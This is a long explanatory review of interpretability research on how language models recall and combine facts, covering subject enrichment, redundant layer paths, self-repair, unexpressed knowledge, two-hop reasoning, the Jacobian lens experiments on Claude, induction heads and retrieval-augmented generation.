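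The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, although preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Listing answers without repeating them

Some relations have many correct attributes. A model asked for three American cities might write "Los Angeles, San Francisco, Seattle", and at each step it has to recall cities without repeating any. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct do this less efficiently than if different heads recalled a different city each time.

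At every step, attention in the middle layers brings information about the country to the final position, and the MLPs there raise the scores of all three cities, including any that the model has already written. From about layer 28, attention heads attend to the earlier answers and lower those answers' scores, and the MLPs strengthen that effect. For example, after the model has written "Los Angeles", it recalls Los Angeles again and then suppresses it.

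Yan and Jia used causal tracing to confirm that both the country and the earlier answers matter. In both cases, restoring the most important activations changed the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 or more. The earlier answers also help the MLPs recall new ones.

The two models listed three correct cities for about 70 per cent of countries, but three correct songs or films for only 10 to 15 per cent of artists and actors. Some of those failures came from strict marking, which rejected "Mission: Impossible" when the dataset contained only the full title of a sequel. Yan and Jia analysed only fully correct lists, so their account doesn't explain why a model repeats itself or invents a song.

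### More than one path to a fact

The three-stage account treats enrichment as a single stage, without saying which layers a particular fact needs. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for a minimal set: layers that are enough to prepare the subject's name for the answer, none of which the model can do without. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, on 2,000 prompts each. All the answers were single tokens that the model predicted correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the answer is "German", and the search goes as follows:

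1. Copy the activations at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into every higher layer, so that the name gets no further processing. Find the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German". In the researchers' illustration, this is layer 9.
2. Run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" and save the activations at his name.
3. Feed Merkel's original embeddings directly into a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with the activations for Gates. A jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so it skips too much. A jump to layer 4 still gives "German".
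4. Start again from the output of layer 4 and look for the longest jump that works, which leads to layer 8. Continue until the name needs no more processing.

Using the activations for Gates makes this a strict test. If the model's processing of a later word depends on Merkel's name in a skipped layer, it gets information about Gates instead.

The models finished processing the name early, on average at layer 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen. The average path had 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A third of LLaMA's paths and 79 per cent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. No single layer held the fact, but many layers were not needed to recall it.

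The researchers then continued the search past the point where processing normally finished. They found a different path to the same answer in 80.1 per cent of cases for LLaMA and 82.7 per cent for Qwen. These alternative paths were longer, at 9.5 and 10.5 steps on average, and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, the start of the first path and the end of the alternative could be joined into another working path.

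The finished activations for the name were often not enough. When the researchers kept only these and replaced all activations in lower layers with those for Gates, LLaMA failed on 44.5 per cent of prompts and Qwen on 56 per cent. In such cases, processing later words seems to require information from the name at an intermediate stage, as well as the fully enriched vector that an attention head reads.

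Hochman and colleagues propose that this explains why edits such as ROME's can succeed in layers that tracing did not identify, because an edit only has to disrupt a step the calculation needs.

The alternative paths are the least certain part of the study. The researchers showed that they can make the model use these paths, but they say it is unclear whether the model uses them in a normal run. The deeper paths might be useless remnants of training. The search also took the longest available jump each time and tried only two limits on depth, so it probably missed other paths. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier activations instead of those for Gates, path lengths hardly changed, but LLaMA's alternative paths ended near layer 18 instead of 14. The location of an alternative path therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

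### Self-repair after damage

Redundancy makes it hard to measure a component's importance by removing it. In the Colosseum table, taking out the subject heads lowers Italy's score from 6 to 4, but Italy still comes first, ahead of Spain at 3.5.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable one set of attention heads in a real model, other heads become more important. As a result, the effect of removing a component can differ greatly from its direct contribution to the answer.

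Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this in models of several families and sizes by removing individual heads while the models processed ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes overshot the original effect. Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, because removing a head's output can shrink the stream, and the final rescaling then enlarges what is left. Another part came from small groups of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when it is missing.

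*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether "repair" is the right word. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later component always subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the head adds. Removing the head takes away the 5, but also the subtraction of 2, so the score falls by only 3. The later component still works the same way, but the smaller fall makes it look as if the model has replaced the missing 2. The paper argues that this kind of opposition is already present in the undamaged model.

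Its evidence includes the attention heads that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The answer, "Mary", is already in the sentence, so the task doesn't test recall from the weights. It is not known whether the alternative paths for facts about Merkel work the same way.

### What remains of the three stages

The best-supported part of the account is that information about the subject collects at its name and that later positions depend on this information. Hochman and colleagues confirmed this in newer models. When they let the model finish processing the name and then replaced the name's activations with those for Gates, the model stopped giving the correct answer in more than 99 per cent of cases.

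The claim that early MLPs contribute most to recall does not apply to all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last token of the subject in models based on Qwen. GPT-2 and GPT-J may rely more on early MLPs than these models do.

Evidence also supports the second stage, in which the final position receives information about the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), which still treats the overall account as canonical, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers isolated this information there and transplanted it into other prompts. However, the additive results mean that the relation not only guides a search of the subject's attributes but also directly raises the scores of plausible answers.

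Extraction by attention is one of several mechanisms that contribute to recall. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found a similar mixture in four open models for facts that change over time, such as who leads a country in a given year. In one route, the year changes the representation at the subject's last token, and attention heads then extract the result. In the other, attention carries information about the year directly to the final position, where MLPs use it to favor the right answer. The models use both routes for most questions, and the effects add up. The original account therefore describes one important route reasonably well, but recall doesn't have to go through three separate stages in order.

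### Facts a model stores but doesn't produce

Nearly all these experiments used questions that the models answered correctly. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model may not have stored the fact or may have failed to retrieve it.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, distinguished between these possibilities by teaching small models invented facts. They first trained one model on statements such as "The capital of A is B" and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both models identically on new capitals, using only statements. Each model completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:" instead, the first model was correct 0.0 per cent of the time and the second 97.7 per cent.

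Since both models had learned the new capitals equally well, the difference must come from the earlier training. Even earlier training that paired countries with the wrong capitals helped the model retrieve the new facts. But the benefit was limited, as the prompt "- Capital of X:" is very close to one of the five forms, and on a less similar prompt, "X capital:", the second model scored only 22.7 per cent.

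The failure arose at the final position. When Jang and colleagues replaced the activations at that position with those from a successful prompt, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 per cent. Replacing the activations at the country's name had no effect. In terms of the three stages, the model seems to have had the information it needed about the country, but the final position was in the wrong state to retrieve the capital. Most of the detailed tests used a model with only 410 million parameters, and commercial chatbots are exposed to questions in far more forms, so such a complete failure is unlikely in ChatGPT.

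Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unexpressed knowledge in three ordinary open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Their measure of knowledge for a question was:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

They ranked the answers in two separate ways, by the model's own output probabilities and with a linear probe trained on its activations. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's output probabilities ranked only three pairs correctly, so K = 3/8, and put "BMW" first. The probe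 ranked all eight pairs correctly.

Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best score from output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The term "hidden knowledge" may overstate some of these findings. The probe used activations from a text that already contained the proposed answer, so its task was closer to recognition than recall. The researchers kept the tested facts out of the probe's training, so it could not have learned those answers there. Still, a model that can recognise "Volvo Buses" as the right answer may not be able to produce that name from the question alone.

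Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied the same problem in commercial models, whose activations they could not inspect. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave the models the passage leading up to each one. They counted a fact as stored if the model could then supply it, either by completing the last sentence or by answering a question put in its place. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both from 2025, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this standard. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them.

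The definitions account for some of that gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, but it counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four questions, two in each direction. The difference in recall between popular and rare facts is harder to explain this way. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones.

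The reversal curse looks partly like a retrieval problem too. GPT-5 scored 74 per cent on reversed questions, compared with 82.9 per cent on the others, but it did no worse on reversed questions when it could choose from a list of answers. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so these results don't show that chatbots have stored nearly everything a user might ask about.

Writing out a chain of thought let the models built for such reasoning recall 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so the benefit must have come from something else. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes in Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of which was extra computation. On one set of questions, the model's accuracy was 20.6 per cent without reasoning and 26.2 per cent when its reasoning was replaced with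 "Let me think." repeated to the same length. A single "Let me think." helped less, and very long repetitions eventually made the results worse.

The other cause was that the model often wrote down related facts as it reasoned, which made the answer easier to retrieve. When the researchers switched reasoning off and gave the model a short list of those facts, without any statements that gave away the answer, most of the benefit remained. When the model invented some of these facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

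## How several facts are combined inside the model

To answer some questions, a model needs two stored facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it has to combine the fact that Stevie Wonder sang the song with the fact that his mother was called Lula. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Stevie Wonder, who connects the two facts but isn't named in the question, is called the bridge entity.

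A model can correctly answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" in two ways. It may identify Stevie Wonder internally and then recall his mother, Lula. Or it may have seen "Superstition" and "Lula" together in its training text often enough to link the song directly to the name. This shortcut doesn't help with two facts that no text has put together. It also makes the model harder to correct. If an engineer changes what the model has stored about who sings the song, a model that goes through the singer should also give a new answer about the mother, while one that relies on the shortcut would still give the old answer.

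### Looking for the bridge entity

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used 45,595 two-hop prompts to look for the intermediate step in three Llama 2 models. To test the first hop, they took the stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for "Stevie". They compared this with the score when the prompt named a different song, such as "Thriller". In about 70 per cent of comparisons, the right song gave the higher score in the later layers.

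To test the second hop, the researchers adjusted the activations to increase the score for "Stevie" and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in about 60 per cent of cases. Both tests succeeded in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

That average is not impressive, but results varied widely by question type. For up to 23 per cent of question types, both tests succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Larger models were better at the first hop but hardly any better at the second. The researchers tested only one narrow version of the two-step route, so they may have underestimated how often the models use it. They may also have overestimated it, because they did not remove questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

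### Ruling out shortcuts

A model might correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year without recalling that the year was 1984. Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States", which is also a good guess for any question about a host country. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) found that 85 per cent of an earlier set of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, had a subject and answer that appeared together in a large public collection of training text.

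For their own test, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same one. They also excluded a question if the model still got it right after they removed the subject's name. This left 7,232 questions before the second check, which depended on the model. The models had to answer without writing down the intermediate step, and the researchers calculated:

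latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts

The best of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored only 8.4 and 7.6 per cent. These totals mostly reflect questions in which the bridge entity is a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. On those, Claude scored 6.7 per cent and GPT-4o 5.7. When the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, they scored 82.6 and 84.5 per cent. There were only 166 country questions, so those scores are approximate, but the gap is far too large to be due to sampling error.

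Without the precautions against shortcuts, scores on similar questions were about three times as high, so shortcuts explain much of the success in less careful tests, though not all of it. The researchers could check this most directly with OLMo 7B, because its makers published all its training data. At some point in training, the model answered 13 of 110 suitable two-hop questions correctly, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the two separate facts first. No training sequence contained both the subject and the answer.

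### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes the best-known case of two-hop recall in a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their main tool was an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output token.

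In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital city. These and the Texas features together raise the score of "Austin".

The graph describes a simplified substitute for the model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

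The researchers then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should have made no difference. Swapping in something other than a US state also worked, but sometimes needed stronger activation.

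Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude uses the two-step route alongside a shortcut, in which Dallas supports "Austin" without Texas in between. Both can operate at once because every component adds to the same scores, as in the Colosseum example. The swap shows that the state can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the two-step route contributes in a normal run, since a strong push towards California might outweigh the shortcut. The Dallas example was also selected from the successes, and the researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

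### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph depends on a large dictionary of features, and someone has to work out what each feature means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, a less demanding method that turns the activations at one position and layer into a ranked list of words.

The older method, the logit lens, multiplies the stream directly by the unembedding matrix, which works poorly in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens first converts the stream into the form it would take at the model's final layer.

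To find the conversion, the researchers calculate what happens after a tiny change to one number in the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a grid of all these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of a starting number and a final number. The lens uses an average of many such grids:

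J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at the chosen layer and position, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. To read a stream h, the researchers then calculate:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

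Averaging separates a direction's usual effect on what the model is likely to say from its effect in one prompt. In an invented example, a small push along a direction for spiders raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of 1,000 prompts. In the one prompt that asks about the number of legs, it also raises the score of "8" by 50. Using the Jacobian for that prompt alone, the lens would label the direction "8". Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the push raises "spider" by 1 and "8" by only 0.05, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

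This gives one direction per layer for every token in the vocabulary. Typically only about 25 are clearly active at once. The J-space contains everything that a small number of these directions can add up to, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists of words begin to make sense about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, they mostly show the next word of the output.

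The lens can show a calculation in progress. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. Activation patching confirmed that the intermediate results affected the answer at those depths.

### Swapping the intermediate step

A word can appear in the lens without the model using it, so the researchers tested for use by swapping concepts while Claude was answering. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers. The swap exchanges the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the stream and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, 4 units of spider and 0.5 of ant would become 0.5 of spider and 4 of ant. After the swap, Claude answers "6".

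Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the matching new answer the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to use "spider" before it has found the number of legs. The researchers compared swaps of this intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths, and the concept swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier. This is evidence against the objection that the spider direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly.

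They also tested whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activations. For each intermediate concept, they found a direction without using the lens, by averaging the activations from several prompts that implied the concept. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent.

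A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing Claude's representation of France with that of China changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, also reports that the currency became the yuan. Because the swap was the same each time, the components that recall these different facts must all be able to use the same representation of the country.

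France is a favourable example. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101, or 53 per cent. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words.

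### Removing the J-space

If the J-space carries intermediate results, a model without it should do badly on two-hop questions but still manage many other tasks. The researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the test would not simply block the answer.

Sonnet 4.5 normally got nearly all of the two-hop prompts right. Its accuracy fell to almost zero when researchers removed the directions over the widest range of layers. It could still write fluently, classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and do well on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Its predictions for most words in ordinary text changed much less than its two-hop answers.

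Sonnet also got worse at other tasks. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on summaries, translation, sonnets and TriviaQA, in which a model has to produce the answer to a trivia question itself. The TriviaQA result seems to conflict with Anthropic's summary, which lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The scores fit a narrower claim, that a model can recognise a correct fact among several choices without the J-space but often needs it to produce one.

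The model can also use the same information in more than one way. The researchers showed Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. The model apparently needs to look up "Spanish" in the J-space to combine the language with another fact, but not to continue a text in Spanish.

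### Planning a rhyme

Some combinations involve words that the model has not written yet. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in the right sound. Claude sometimes chooses the rhyme before writing the line, instead of looking for one only when it reaches the end.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" from another poem, which affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan.

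In the lens experiments, a newer model behaved the same way. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned word was already shaping the words that led up to it.

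### What the lens misses

The lens has a direction only for concepts that fit in one token. A longer name may appear in pieces or not at all, which probably explains some of the failed swaps. The output is also a plain list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a researcher can see which concepts are active but not how the model connects them. Researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space. The lens also finds little in the first third of the layers, though the model may hold relevant information there in a form the lens can't detect.

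Anthropic invited outside experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability to comment. It also released its code and helped set up a demonstration on open-weight models, so other researchers can test whether those models work the same way. Earlier work gives some support to the basic two-hop result. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find bridge entities (the unstated links between two facts) in middle layers, and had changed models' answers by patching along the corresponding directions.

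Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a newer version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every token position equal weight in its average, although some positions contribute very noisy rates of change. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the results using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that produce poor lists. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out irrelevant words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed intermediate steps more reliably than the original, but they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

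### Why the second hop fails

A model can know both facts and still get the two-hop question wrong. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, investigated this in Llama 2 7B with questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The answer is Leopold. In 568 questions of this kind, they compared the model's scores for three candidates:

| Candidate | Example | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
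| Correct answer | Leopold | 52.3% |
| Bridge entity | Maria, Mozart's mother | 42.4% |
| Second relation applied to the original person | Constanze, Mozart's wife | 5.3% |

In nearly nine out of ten errors, the model had stopped at the bridge entity.

Word order is part of the reason. Attention doesn't use later words, so the stream at "mother" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In its upper layers, that stream already favours "Maria" as the next word. A later position that reads it therefore picks up a bias towards "Maria", along with information that could help identify her husband.

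The order of the layers adds to the problem. Llama 2 7B adds general information about a person mainly in layers 7 to 20, and combines it with a relation, such as "spouse", mainly in layers 20 to 31. When the model failed, the information about Maria reached the later position from "mother" at around layer 28, so only the last few layers could use it to find Leopold. Those layers raised Leopold's score, but the same information raised Maria's more.

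*Hopping Too Late* (2024) had already suggested that the first hop can finish too late for the second. It tested a fix called back-patching, which copies a representation from a later layer into an earlier one so that the model can process it again. Yu and colleagues built a similar path into the network so that lower layers could use the output of higher ones. With this addition, a one-layer model matched a two-layer one on arithmetic, and four existing language models improved on five reasoning datasets.

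The bridge entity's late arrival may not explain every failure. *CaKE* (2025), which studied Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, suggests that the entity can be present but represented too weakly to trigger the second hop.

Training can also store a fact where the second hop can't use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small eight-layer transformers on invented facts. The models learned every fact on its own, but training combined only some of them into two-hop questions. The models later answered new two-hop questions correctly if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, they almost always failed, even after much longer training.

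The bridge entity was present by layer 5, so the failure was in the second hop. When the model answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers had found the answer by that point, and the upper layers only had to turn it into an output. The upper layers had therefore never learned to recall the second fact from the bridge entity. To do both hops in one pass, a model effectively needs the second fact stored twice, in the lower layers for direct questions and in the upper layers for use as a second hop.

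Two experiments supported this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal representations instead of words as input, and performance improved greatly. It also improved when they made the upper and lower halves share weights and ran the model's output through them again, because the second pass could then use the facts in the lower layers.

These models were small and trained on artificial data, but the result may help explain the gap between countries and years. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries together or in combination. The upper layers would then have been trained more often to retrieve a country's anthem from an internal representation of the country than to retrieve a Nobel Prize winner from that of a year.

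### Why writing the steps out helps

If the model first writes "Mozart's mother is Maria", it splits the two-hop question into two one-hop questions. The name is now a token in the text, so on the next run it enters at the first layer. The model can then use all its layers to recall Maria's husband, including the lower ones it could not use for this step before.

GPT-4o combined the facts correctly on 92.8 per cent of the shortcut-free questions when it wrote out its reasoning, and on 7.6 per cent when it didn't. The difference between countries and years was also much smaller with written reasoning. Larger models gained much more from written reasoning than from their size alone when answering directly.

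Separate evidence comes from the J-space experiments, in which researchers removed the most active J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5. The model then did much better on school-level maths problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer immediately. The written steps apparently stored intermediate results that would otherwise have had to be in the J-space. Two-hop failures are therefore most likely when a product skips written reasoning to answer faster or a user asks for only the answer.

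## How the conversation and fetched documents enter the answer

If a user pastes in a staff list and asks who runs the Leeds office, attention heads have to carry the name from the pasted text to the position where the answer begins, because the model's weights can't contain a list it has only just received.

### Copying from earlier text

The simplest copying mechanism is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Suppose a letter mentions "Zelmira Quast", an invented name, and later repeats "Zelmira". The model can predict "Quast" even if the name appeared nowhere in its training data. If each name is one token, it works like this:

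1. In one layer, an attention head at "Quast" copies information from the token just before it. The stream at "Quast" now records that "Zelmira" came first.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Zelmira" computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Zelmira". The best match is "Quast".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the score of "Quast" as the next token.

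Attention can concentrate almost entirely on one match. If "Quast" gets an attention score of 6 and 20 other positions get 0, "Quast" receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95 per cent, of the attention. The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head uses the first head's output.

Questions rarely repeat a document's wording. The staff list may read "Leeds: Priya Nair, branch manager", while the question asks who "runs" the office. Queries and keys are learned vectors, so attention heads can also match words with related meanings. This lookup also explains why models can easily reverse a fact stated in the conversation. If the conversation contains a sentence naming Tom Cruise and his mother, both names come before the question, so attention can use either name to find the other.

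### Using the text to select a stored fact

Some answers depend on the conversation without appearing in it. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?" The model can infer from the examples which relation to use, but it has to get "Poland" from its weights. An induction head can't copy the answer, because "Poland" isn't in the prompt.

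Huang and colleagues studied this in a transformer with one attention head and one MLP. They built the MLP to store facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an answer, and to return the third part when given any two. They then trained the attention head on sequences such as "Alice → New York, Bob → Chicago, Jack → ?", where the model had to output first the relation, "was born in", and then Jack's birthplace, Boston.

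The head learned to give equal attention to the subject and answer in each pair, but different amounts to different pairs. The difference is useful because the MLP squares its inputs, so a relation's score is found by adding the attention on each subject and the answer linked to it, squaring each total, and summing the squares. Suppose Alice and New York each get 0.3 of the attention, and Bob and Chicago each get 0.1. The correct relation scores (0.3 + 0.3)² + (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.40. A relation that swaps the cities, linking Alice to Chicago and Bob to New York, scores (0.3 + 0.1)² + (0.1 + 0.3)² = 0.32. If all four tokens got 0.2, both relations would score 0.32 and the model couldn't tell them apart.

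As few as eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, because the model only had to learn how to use facts it already stored. Huang and colleagues prove that without the intermediate step of training on the relation, their restricted model can't get more than a third of the answers right. The same attention pattern appeared when the MLP had learned its facts instead of having them built in. However, nobody has shown that commercial chatbots solve such prompts this way.

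### Finding documents to put in front of the model

A chatbot that relies on its weights for a company's rules may invent a rule. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) cites an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer a non-existent rule about claiming a bereavement fare after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable.

Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to prevent this by finding documents that bear on a question and adding their text to the model's input before it answers. In a typical system, software first splits the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, usually a separate and smaller network, then turns each passage into one vector. It is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

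When a customer asks a question, the system forms a query. If the customer has been discussing bereavement fares and asks "Can I still claim it afterwards?", a model may rewrite this as "claim bereavement fare after travel", because "it" is useless as a search term. The embedding model then turns the query into a vector, q, and the system compares it with each passage vector, d:

cosine similarity = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

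The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough for an invented example. Let the query be q = (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3:

| Passage | Vector | Length | q · d | Cosine similarity |
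|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for bereavement fares | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 14 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Claims for lost baggage | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 10 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| History of the fleet | (0, 12, 5) | 13 | 22 | 22/39 = 0.56 |

The fleet history has the largest dot product only because its vector is long. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors moves the fleet history to last place and puts the passage on bereavement fares first.

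The software then inserts the top few passages into the model's input, usually with labels and an instruction to answer from them. Attention heads can copy from these passages as the model writes the reply. The model has no access to the lower-ranked passages.

A passage with a high cosine similarity is about the right subject but may still be incorrect. Last year's fare rules may score as high as this year's, and a passage that allows late claims may score about the same as one that forbids them. Many systems therefore combine vector search with keyword search, or use a second model to rerank the best candidates.

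ChatEurope (2026), a project by European media partners, reported on its chatbot, which answers questions about the EU only from a curated collection of news articles. The chatbot received nearly 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team needed custom software to get the articles into the database, but found it harder to make the model rely on them instead of its general knowledge. The fastest model left out details in the articles, so the team switched to a slower, more capable one. Questions that named a topic, place and period got the best answers, while with vaguer questions the system was more likely to use articles from the wrong period.

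### What OpenAI says about search and memory

OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT ranks web search results using "multiple factors" intended to find relevant and reliable information, but OpenAI does not say whether cosine similarity is one of them. A website can appear in the results only if it allows OpenAI's search crawler, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will appear. Along with the rewritten query, ChatGPT may send a search provider the user's general location, estimated from the IP address, but it doesn't send the address itself. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* described the feature at its 2024 launch as using a version of GPT-4o with extra training for search, along with outside search providers and content supplied directly by publishers.

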